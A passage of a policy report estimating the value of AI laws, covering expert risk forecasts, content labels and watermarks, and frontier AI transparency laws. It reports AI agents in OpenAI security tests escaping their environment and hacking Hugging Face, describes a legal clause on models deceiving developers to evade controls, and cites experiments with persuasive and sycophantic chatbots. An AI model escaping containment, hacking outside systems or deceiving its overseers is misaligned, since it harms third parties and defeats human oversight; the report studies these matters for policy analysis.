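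Researchers can also ask experts for probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. The 272 participants rated 24 risks over the five years to late 2030, first under business as usual and then assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

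On average, the experts put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe at 21.5 percent under business as usual and 12 percent with the mitigations. For weapons and cyberattacks, the estimates were 21 and 12 percent. The experts evidently expected the whole package to remove a little under half of each risk. A single disclosure law can hardly do more than a package that might include it, so these reductions are a useful upper limit on what such a law would achieve.

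The study can't show how much of the fall is due to any one measure. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages. They also warn that the figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

R also depends heavily on how the harm is defined. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates of the chance by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Multiplying R from the Delphi study by e from a discussion of human extinction would combine estimates about different harms.

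Experts may also be swayed by how much people talk about a risk. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their respondents to name their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth of the 24 risks, but it came 20th when specialists rated its severity. Public attention might explain the gap, or the severity scale might have left out something the experts cared about.

### Conditional forecasts and risk models

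A conditional forecast is more specific. The forecaster estimates a risk in an imagined situation, then estimates it again with one measure added. The difference between the two is a direct estimate of what the measure would achieve in that situation.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports how likely 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters thought it was that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

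The institute then added two measures. Companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell to 0.4 percent, so the experts expected the pair to remove about two thirds of the risk in that scenario, far more than either invented law removes. That is plausible because the measures target a step that is hard to avoid in building a virus, which is getting its genetic material.

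Most of the same experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Forecasters have also guessed too high. In a randomised trial in 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus, some with access to AI models and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40 percent for the AI group.

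The models in that trial are now well out of date, so it is poor evidence about how much AI could help a novice today, but it is better evidence about forecasters. They had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. Estimating e, like making the second forecast, requires predicting what happens when people use a system or obey a rule, and the virologists' result suggests that knowing a field well doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

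Risk models split such a judgement into smaller estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing a scenario, such as one kind of criminal attacking one kind of company. For attackers without AI, they estimate how many there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. They then estimate how each number would change if an AI system reached a given score on some test. Every estimate is a range. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a spread of possible losses.

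An analyst can estimate a measure's effect by changing the number it would affect and rerunning the model. Suppose an attack takes five steps and AI has made four of them easy. A rule that halves attackers' success rate at the hard step halves the number of successful attacks, but one that withholds AI's help with an easy step may achieve nothing, because attackers can manage that step in other ways. Two rules that look equally strict can therefore have very different values of e.

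*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, models a lone attacker who causes an epidemic, using past cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. If AI made 10 percent of science graduates newly able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Stating the result in expected deaths lets readers compare a measure against this risk with one against a smaller but more frequent harm.

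These models are still new. Murray and colleagues note that they are hard to check because there is little data on harm traceable to AI, and don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that the field has no agreed state of the art, although the largest developers are supposed to use "state of the art" methods under the EU's code of practice. Nobody has a list of most of the ways in which a general-purpose AI system might fail, like the one engineers can draw up for a nuclear reactor.

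### The record of AI forecasts

Most of these estimates also assume some rate of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

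Todd says he also underestimated the pace of AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

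Forecasts have been more accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, so forecasters can misjudge AI's capabilities and still be right about its wider effects.

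If forecasts keep underestimating how fast AI's abilities improve, d is the factor most likely to be wrong. A law written around today's models will fit the technology for less time than its drafters expect. A strong law that needs six years to pass will miss more of the risk than its supporters assume. That is an argument for weaker laws that can pass now, provided they don't delay the strong one further.

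### What companies would have done anyway

Advocates often leave n out, perhaps because they don't like to think that their work would have happened anyway. One writer on AI safety has argued that n is particularly low for safety work that companies have a commercial reason to do. A company spends on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar from scandals, lawsuits and lost customers. If a charity funds something that the company would have found worth funding a few months later, the company can spend less, and total spending on safety hardly changes. Companies' commercial reasons for safety work have become much stronger since AI systems broke out of their tests and hacked outside organisations in 2026, so the argument now applies to more of that work. The writer would rather fund policy advocacy or research on how to verify a treaty, because no company would pay for either.

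The second part of the argument is harder to accept. Visible failures make companies and governments more willing to act, so work that prevents small failures may also prevent the reaction to them. In the long run, such work could achieve nothing or even do slight harm. This depends on the failures staying small and on governments responding well to them, and neither is certain. Preventing a failure also definitely benefits whoever would have suffered from it.

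The first part of the argument also applies to law, but a law's n can change over time. A legal duty binds unwilling companies, and it still binds a careful company that changes its mind. If Dickens is right that companies will drop their safety frameworks when these become inconvenient, a law requiring frameworks might have an n of 0.1 today and 0.9 in the year when following one would delay an important release. An estimate of n should give most weight to the times when the risk is greatest, which may also be when companies are least willing to take precautions voluntarily.

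### Do measures really differ thirtyfold?

Gaps as large as the one between the two invented laws are common in fields where researchers have measured results. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compared about 100 health programmes in developing countries by the years of healthy life each saved per dollar. The best were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median and 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. A funder who picked a programme at random would usually get one far below the average, because a few exceptional programmes pull the average up.

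80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), also by Todd, looked for the same pattern elsewhere and mostly found it. In large collections of studies on health, education, social policy and climate, the top 2.5 percent of programmes were about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average. About a fifth of the American social programmes studied made people worse off.

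But Todd thinks the true differences are smaller than the measured ones. A programme can rank first because it is good or because errors in its study inflated its result, and the top programmes have usually had some luck. Better evidence then tends to lower their estimates, which is called regression to the mean. In the data that Ord used, insecticide-treated bednets saved 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. By 2022, figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6. Bednets were still among the best options, but the first estimate was about 15 times too high. Overall, Todd guesses that someone choosing in advance can expect the best measurable programmes to be 3 to 10 times as good as the average.

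Estimates for AI laws involve much more guesswork than studies of bednets, so they should shrink more. Suppose someone initially expects the two invented laws to be equally effective, and thinks that errors in such estimates are about as large as the real differences between laws. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the best guess at the true ratio is then the square root of the estimated one, about 5 instead of 30. The break-even rises from 3.4 points to about 18, and the weak law looks much safer to support. But starting from equality may be too generous to the weak law, because we would expect a rule that can keep a dangerous model off the market to do more than one that requires a report about it.

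The spread may also be narrower in policy because the best measures are harder to pass. In the health data, a programme's cost had little to do with how much good it did, so some cheap programmes did a great deal of good. But companies fight hardest against the rules that would constrain them most, so a given budget is likely to add less to a law's chance of passing the more effective the law is. This makes the gap between campaigns smaller than the gap between laws. In the worked example, the laws differed thirtyfold, but the campaigns for them came out nearly equal.

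The spread may also be wider than measured, because studies of cost-effectiveness mostly leave out lobbying and policy change, which are hard to measure. 80,000 Hours counts these among the most effective things philanthropists have ever paid for, and guesses that including them would widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. So a large gap between two AI measures is credible, but a gap that rests on a single optimistic guess is probably smaller than it looks.

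### False precision and long chains

Some researchers reject this kind of arithmetic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

The objection is strongest against R. But R is the same for two laws that address the same harm, so it cancels out of a comparison between them. The strong law in the example does 30 times as much as the weak one whether R is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and the break-even stays at 3.4 points. R matters in choosing between different harms, such as deepfakes and engineered epidemics, or in deciding whether a risk deserves any effort at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much harder to answer in those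 cases.

It also applies to e, which doesn't cancel. If each of the six fractions could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of five or six, because independent errors partly offset each other. If all six erred the same way, the product would be wrong by a factor of 64. A result of 0.0432 points should therefore be read as "a few hundredths of a point, perhaps much more or less". It is sensible to report the result as a range and to act on it only if the conclusion holds across most of that range.

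Refusing to estimate a measure's effect can also bias decisions. Casper and colleagues point out that evidence accumulates fastest about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. A legislator who acts only on solid data will therefore keep choosing measures against familiar harms, even if a measure against an unfamiliar one would do more good.

Another problem is that long chains of fractions tend to produce small answers. If the six fractions are each 0.9, their product is 0.53, but if they are each 0.8, it is 0.26, so slightly more pessimism at every step halves the result. Splitting one factor into three usually lowers the answer further, because few people will write 0.99 for a step that could conceivably go wrong. A comparison of two measures should use the same steps for both, so that the bias affects them about equally.

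The chain also gives the wrong estimate if the factors rise and fall together. A law's k, e and d might all be 0.9 if the government takes it seriously and all 0.1 if it doesn't, with even odds of each. Each factor then averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.125. But the law's true average effect is halfway between 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 0.365, almost three times as much. Jackson and colleagues criticise some simple risk models for treating linked quantities as independent. Bayesian networks, in which the chance of each event depends on the events that lead to it, can avoid this error, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them for its attack scenarios. But they need many more estimates from experts, and experts find those estimates hard to make.

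Even for a single factor, a best guess can mislead. Someone who thinks a reporting law has a 90 percent chance of removing 1 percent of the risk and a 10 percent chance of removing half of it might write down 0.01 for e, the most likely value. The average is 0.059, about six times as much. For most purposes it is enough to imagine two or three futures, such as one where the regulator is competent and one where companies ignore the law, calculate the whole product in each, and average the results, weighted by each future's probability.

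## Labels, watermarks and chatbot disclosure

Most people will never read a company's safety framework, but many have seen an "AI-generated" tag on a video or a notice above a chat window. These measures are also much easier to evaluate than a law meant to prevent catastrophe. Researchers can show a labelled message to some people and an unlabelled one to others, so they can estimate e, the fraction of the harm that a measure prevents where companies comply, from experiments instead of guessing it.

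### How the marks work

A visible label is text or an icon on or beside an image, video or article, meant to stop viewers from mistaking something artificial for something real. Whoever adds the label must first know that the item came from an AI system. On social media, the labeler is either the person who posted the item or a platform that has found a hidden mark in it.

A watermark is a hidden mark in the content itself. An image generator can change pixels slightly, in a pattern that viewers don't notice but a detector recognises. One common design for text uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves, with a new split for each word, and makes the model lean towards one half. In 200 words of unmarked writing, about 100 would fall in the favoured half by chance. If the detector finds 130, the text almost certainly came from the model, because fewer than one unmarked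 text in 50,000 would score that high. But if someone rewrites two thirds of the words, the count falls to about 110, and roughly one unmarked text in eleven would score at least that high.

Signed provenance data records where a file came from and how it was edited. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the program or camera that makes a file attaches this record and signs it with a secret key. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the file, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since it was signed. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that this data can prove that a photograph is authentic, but that taking a screenshot removes it.

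### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, people must be told when they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious, and AI-made text, images, video and audio must carry machine-readable marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it, though the rules are looser for art, satire and fiction. ComplianceHub.Wiki notes that generators already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output, but this grace period did not cover deepfake disclosure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

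The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exemption could cover a large share of the people who post AI-made content on social media. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists labels among the steps the largest platforms can take against risks to society, but doesn't strictly require them.

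California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on the same day as Article 50 and covers generators with more than a million monthly users. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), companies that make these generators must put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation. A 2025 amendment extends the law to large platforms from January 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), these platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users instead of removing it.

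California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in effect since 2019, made it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Cooley, a law firm, notes that the law doesn't require bots to identify themselves, although a company that discloses clearly avoids liability under it. Legislators dropped a provision that would have made companies let users report violating bots, according to Epiq. Private citizens can't sue under the law, and the attorney general could seek at most $2,500 per violation, according to Perkins Coie (2019). No enforcement figures seem to have been published, so it is hard to tell whether companies obeyed the law or nobody checked.

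Newer laws concentrate on companion chatbots. California's SB 243 requires their operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human. It also requires a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which goes well beyond a notice.

### Do labels change minds?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that labeling political messages as AI-written does not make them less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The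 AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out an effect much above 2 points either way. Participants had noticed the AI label, and 94.6 percent of those who saw it believed it. But it called the AI an expert, and a less flattering label might have worked better.

AI labels can make a text seem less accurate without changing the opinion people form from it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British people a news article about universal basic income. An AI label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on support for the policy.

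Another difficulty with chatbot notices is that people already know what they are talking to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a political issue. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent EU-style label. In every group, 98 or 99 percent of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30 percent of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one.

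Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Opinions in that group moved by only 6.3 points. Disclosing the instructions halved the chatbot's influence, while disclosing only that it was an AI had no effect. A law could require campaigns to disclose their chatbots' instructions, though a regulator would need a way to check that they described them truthfully.

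Even a specific warning may not protect people from flattery. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot built to take their side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but they remained about as sure they were right and were no more willing to repair the relationship.

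Labels do more for images, perhaps because viewers often can't tell that an image is artificial. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI images that had circulated online. In the first, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the false claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and didn't measurably change people's willingness to share the post. A "manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and also reduced willingness to share. The wording matters because many AI images are harmless, so viewers learn more from a label about deception than from one about how the image was made.

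Even clearer warnings don't remove all of a deepfake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video in which an official admitted to taking a bribe. In the second of their three experiments, 275 participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was 2.14 with no warning, 0.62 for those warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 for a control group who couldn't hear the confession. The warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's influence. The groups were small, and because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story.

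### Does unlabelled content gain credibility?

If viewers learn to expect labels on fakes, they may trust anything without one. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It is based on an earlier finding, described in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, that when fact-checkers flagged only some false news, people found the rest more believable.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the effect of AI labels on 1,354 Europeans and Americans, who judged posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Participants correctly rejected slightly more false claims with AI images when the images were labelled (84.9 percent, compared with 82.1 percent without a label). But people who saw labels on some posts became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with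 AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. Many misleading posts use a real photograph with a false caption, so this side effect could cancel much of the benefit.

### Where the marks get lost

These experiments mostly tested content that was labelled, but many fakes outside the laboratory never get a label. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computer and delete the code that adds a watermark. From 2027, California will bar hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks, but the ban won't affect copies people already have.

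Platforms also fail to label some files that carry marks. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, though not every platform accepted every file. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. TikTok and YouTube failed to label the files made with OpenAI's tools, which carried both C2PA data and watermarks. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the provenance data was gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools look for had generally survived.

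The same researchers examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. Some labels are also easy to miss because Instagram and YouTube put them in the post's description, where viewers have to click to see them.

It is less certain that users ignore notices. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8 percent of participants who saw the basic label remembered it, so inattention doesn't explain why it failed. But people scrolling through a feed are presumably less attentive than paid participants.

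These results give a rough estimate for political deepfakes. If a third of them carry a label, and a label removes between 16 percent of the harm (the reduction in mistaken beliefs that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found) and 60 percent (the reduction in a video's influence that Clark and Lewandowsky found), labelling removes about 5 to 20 percent of the harm overall. The upper figure is generous, because a tag in a feed is much weaker than a warning shown before the video starts. Both figures also leave out the implied truth effect, which would lower them.

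But coverage can improve. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Instagram labelled only 14 percent of AI uploads. In their own test, it labelled 14 of 17 (82 percent). The two tests used different files, but a change that large probably reflects better detection. California's ban on removing provenance data directly addresses one of the main failures.

### Where the benefits might be larger

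Hidden marks may be more valuable than visible labels because they don't depend on how viewers react. Platforms can use them to limit the spread of AI-made spam, and investigators can use them to identify the tool that made a picture. Signed data from a camera could help a court decide whether a video is genuine, which matters more as lawyers become able to dismiss any inconvenient recording as a deepfake. California will extend its law to makers of cameras and other recording devices in 2028. Nobody seems to have measured how often such evidence changes the outcome of a case, and it could decide a few cases but make no difference in most.

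Labels are nearly useless against intimate deepfakes, because the person pictured is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is fake. She needs the picture removed. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request, though copies can spread widely in that time. The EU has gone further by banning AI systems designed to make intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period that, according to FEDIL, ended on December 2, 2026. Removal and bans could have a large effect because they act on the image or the tool instead of on the viewer's beliefs, but there are still no good measurements of how much abuse they prevent.

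The evidence is weakest for children. The chatbot experiments recruited adults for a single conversation, whereas the laws are mainly a response to teenagers who talked to a chatbot for months. A young child may not understand that a chatbot isn't a person, so a reminder could achieve more than it does with adults. A lonely sixteen-year-old probably knows already, and would gain more from a rule about how the chatbot must respond to talk of suicide.

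Fraud is another gap. A criminal who clones a voice to call someone's parents will not add a label, and the call doesn't pass through a platform that might add one. Watermarks could still help the police trace the voice to a commercial service, if the criminal used one.

Against biological weapons or the loss of control of a model, these measures would do very little.

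## Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal directly with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They require companies to describe how they handle these risks, do what they have described, and report serious incidents to the state, but none of them lets the state stop the release of a dangerous model.

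### What the laws require

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Most of the duties fall on the large developers. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, respond to them, and protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. They must follow the framework and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use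 internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and languages. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

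The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that largely tracks the other two but adds a yearly outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The three laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties than in their duties. The Illinois penalties below come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, and the Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York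 terms come from the Hochul office's announcement at signing.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

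Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record.

### Which models escape the threshold?

Training compute may not reliably identify the most powerful models, because companies keep learning to do more with less of it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far less compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

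SB 53 defines a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it. The count includes the initial training on huge amounts of text, the reinforcement learning that then rewards the model for good answers, and any fine-tuning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's reported figure includes reinforcement learning, so most of the year's Claude models seem to fall outside the law's definition. If the figure had covered only the initial training, many of Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold once reinforcement learning was added. The definition doesn't mention the computing that a large model uses to write training material for a smaller one, so a company could argue that this doesn't count.

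SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. A single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded it. But several of the duties apply only to the models above the threshold. A company's framework doesn't have to cover its other models, and the company can release them without a transparency report. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require it to report incidents involving them.

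A company that keeps all its models below the compute threshold is exempt. Nesov guesses that the first Fable model took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer training methods make each operation about three times as effective. If so, a developer could now match that model with roughly 10^26 operations. One more improvement in training efficiency would let a new company build a model as capable as one of the strongest of 2026 without becoming a frontier developer.

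The revenue test leaves a different gap. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product to sell isn't a large developer, so it needs no framework. SB 53's penalties also apply only to large developers, so such a company could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under this law.

The legislature expected the definitions to age, so California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them. A better test will be hard to find. The Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a line drawn too broadly burdens fairly harmless models. Under SB 53, the department should also prefer definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check. Both preferences favour counting training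 operations, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

For now, the law covers a large share of leading companies but a much smaller share of powerful models, so the value of c in the earlier formula depends on which share it stands for. The share of powerful models covered will keep falling unless the legislature changes the threshold.

### Ten minutes of revenue

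SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The maximum fine equals about ten and a half minutes of that revenue, and Illinois's $3 million penalty for a later violation equals about half an hour of it.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Publishing a risk summary costs a large company very little, so the threat of a $1 million fine and some bad publicity is probably enough to make it publish. Following a framework can cost much more. Suppose OpenAI's framework called for another month of tests before a release, and the delay would cost the company 1 percent of that month's revenue, or about $42 million. If the attorney general had a one in four chance of proving a violation,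 the expected fine for releasing without the tests would be $250,000.

The company might not even have to break the law to drop a safeguard that has become expensive. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can attack what it publishes, but the publication requirement doesn't oblige the company to keep the safeguard.

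Companies may fear other laws more. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' hacking. The statutes cited at the top of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices as well as pay penalties. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a fine.

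SB 53 could still help with such cases. Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran risky tests under strict control and constant oversight. A law that makes companies describe their precautions gives prosecutors more statements to compare with what the companies did. It also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the descriptions vague.

### What companies already published

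The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. It complained only that some reported too little or too inconsistently. The law also accepts a system card, the document about tests and limits that companies often release with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information. So when the law took effect, it added little to the frameworks and reports that the leading companies would have published anyway.

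The share is probably much higher for what companies must tell the state in confidence. They had no comparable routine for sending officials summaries of the risks from unreleased models. Those summaries could matter a lot, because the models behind the 2026 hack at the centre of Bonta's suit were experimental ones inside OpenAI.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* defends the package as a "continuous feedback loop" of yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports, which gives courts and regulators a standard to judge companies by. That standard is most valuable when a company wants to break an earlier promise. Companies can rewrite their frameworks, which weakens the protection but doesn't remove it, because they have to make the changes publicly.

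Companies have also disclosed information that SB 53 does not require. In September 2026, nine months after the law took effect, Anthropic began reporting how much of its research is done by AI systems, how well its staff oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company did so because "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". Kaplan later published figures on Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, in response to similar figures from OpenAI's chief scientist.

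These disclosures suggest that a rival's openness can lead a company to reveal information that the law does not bring out. But the companies chose what to reveal and when, and they can stop disclosing it.

### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was using in security tests broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state nevertheless said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

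The definition in the statute explains how that could happen. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- One of the catastrophes that the law describes takes place.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

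Nobody has reported a death or injury from the hack, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so it could only have qualified under the clause on deception. That clause requires deception aimed at the developer, and breaking into another company's systems doesn't meet that requirement by itself.

If an AI system broke into a hundred companies and did $9 million of damage at each, for a total of $900 million, SB 53 would not require a report unless someone was hurt or the system had deceived its developer. The specialists Uuk and colleagues surveyed rated incident reporting above every other measure, but a reporting law can't do much about incidents it doesn't cover.

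Even under a wider definition, reporting would still depend on the developer noticing an incident. The 15-day deadline runs from when a company discovers the incident, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. A duty to report gives the state earlier warning only if companies also monitor their models closely.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI might have contained its agents better under those rules, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in its test environment.

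The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is not public. The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature and the governor its first summary in January 2027, with the details combined and made anonymous. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state does not seem to have announced a penalty under SB 53 or a finding that any company broke it.

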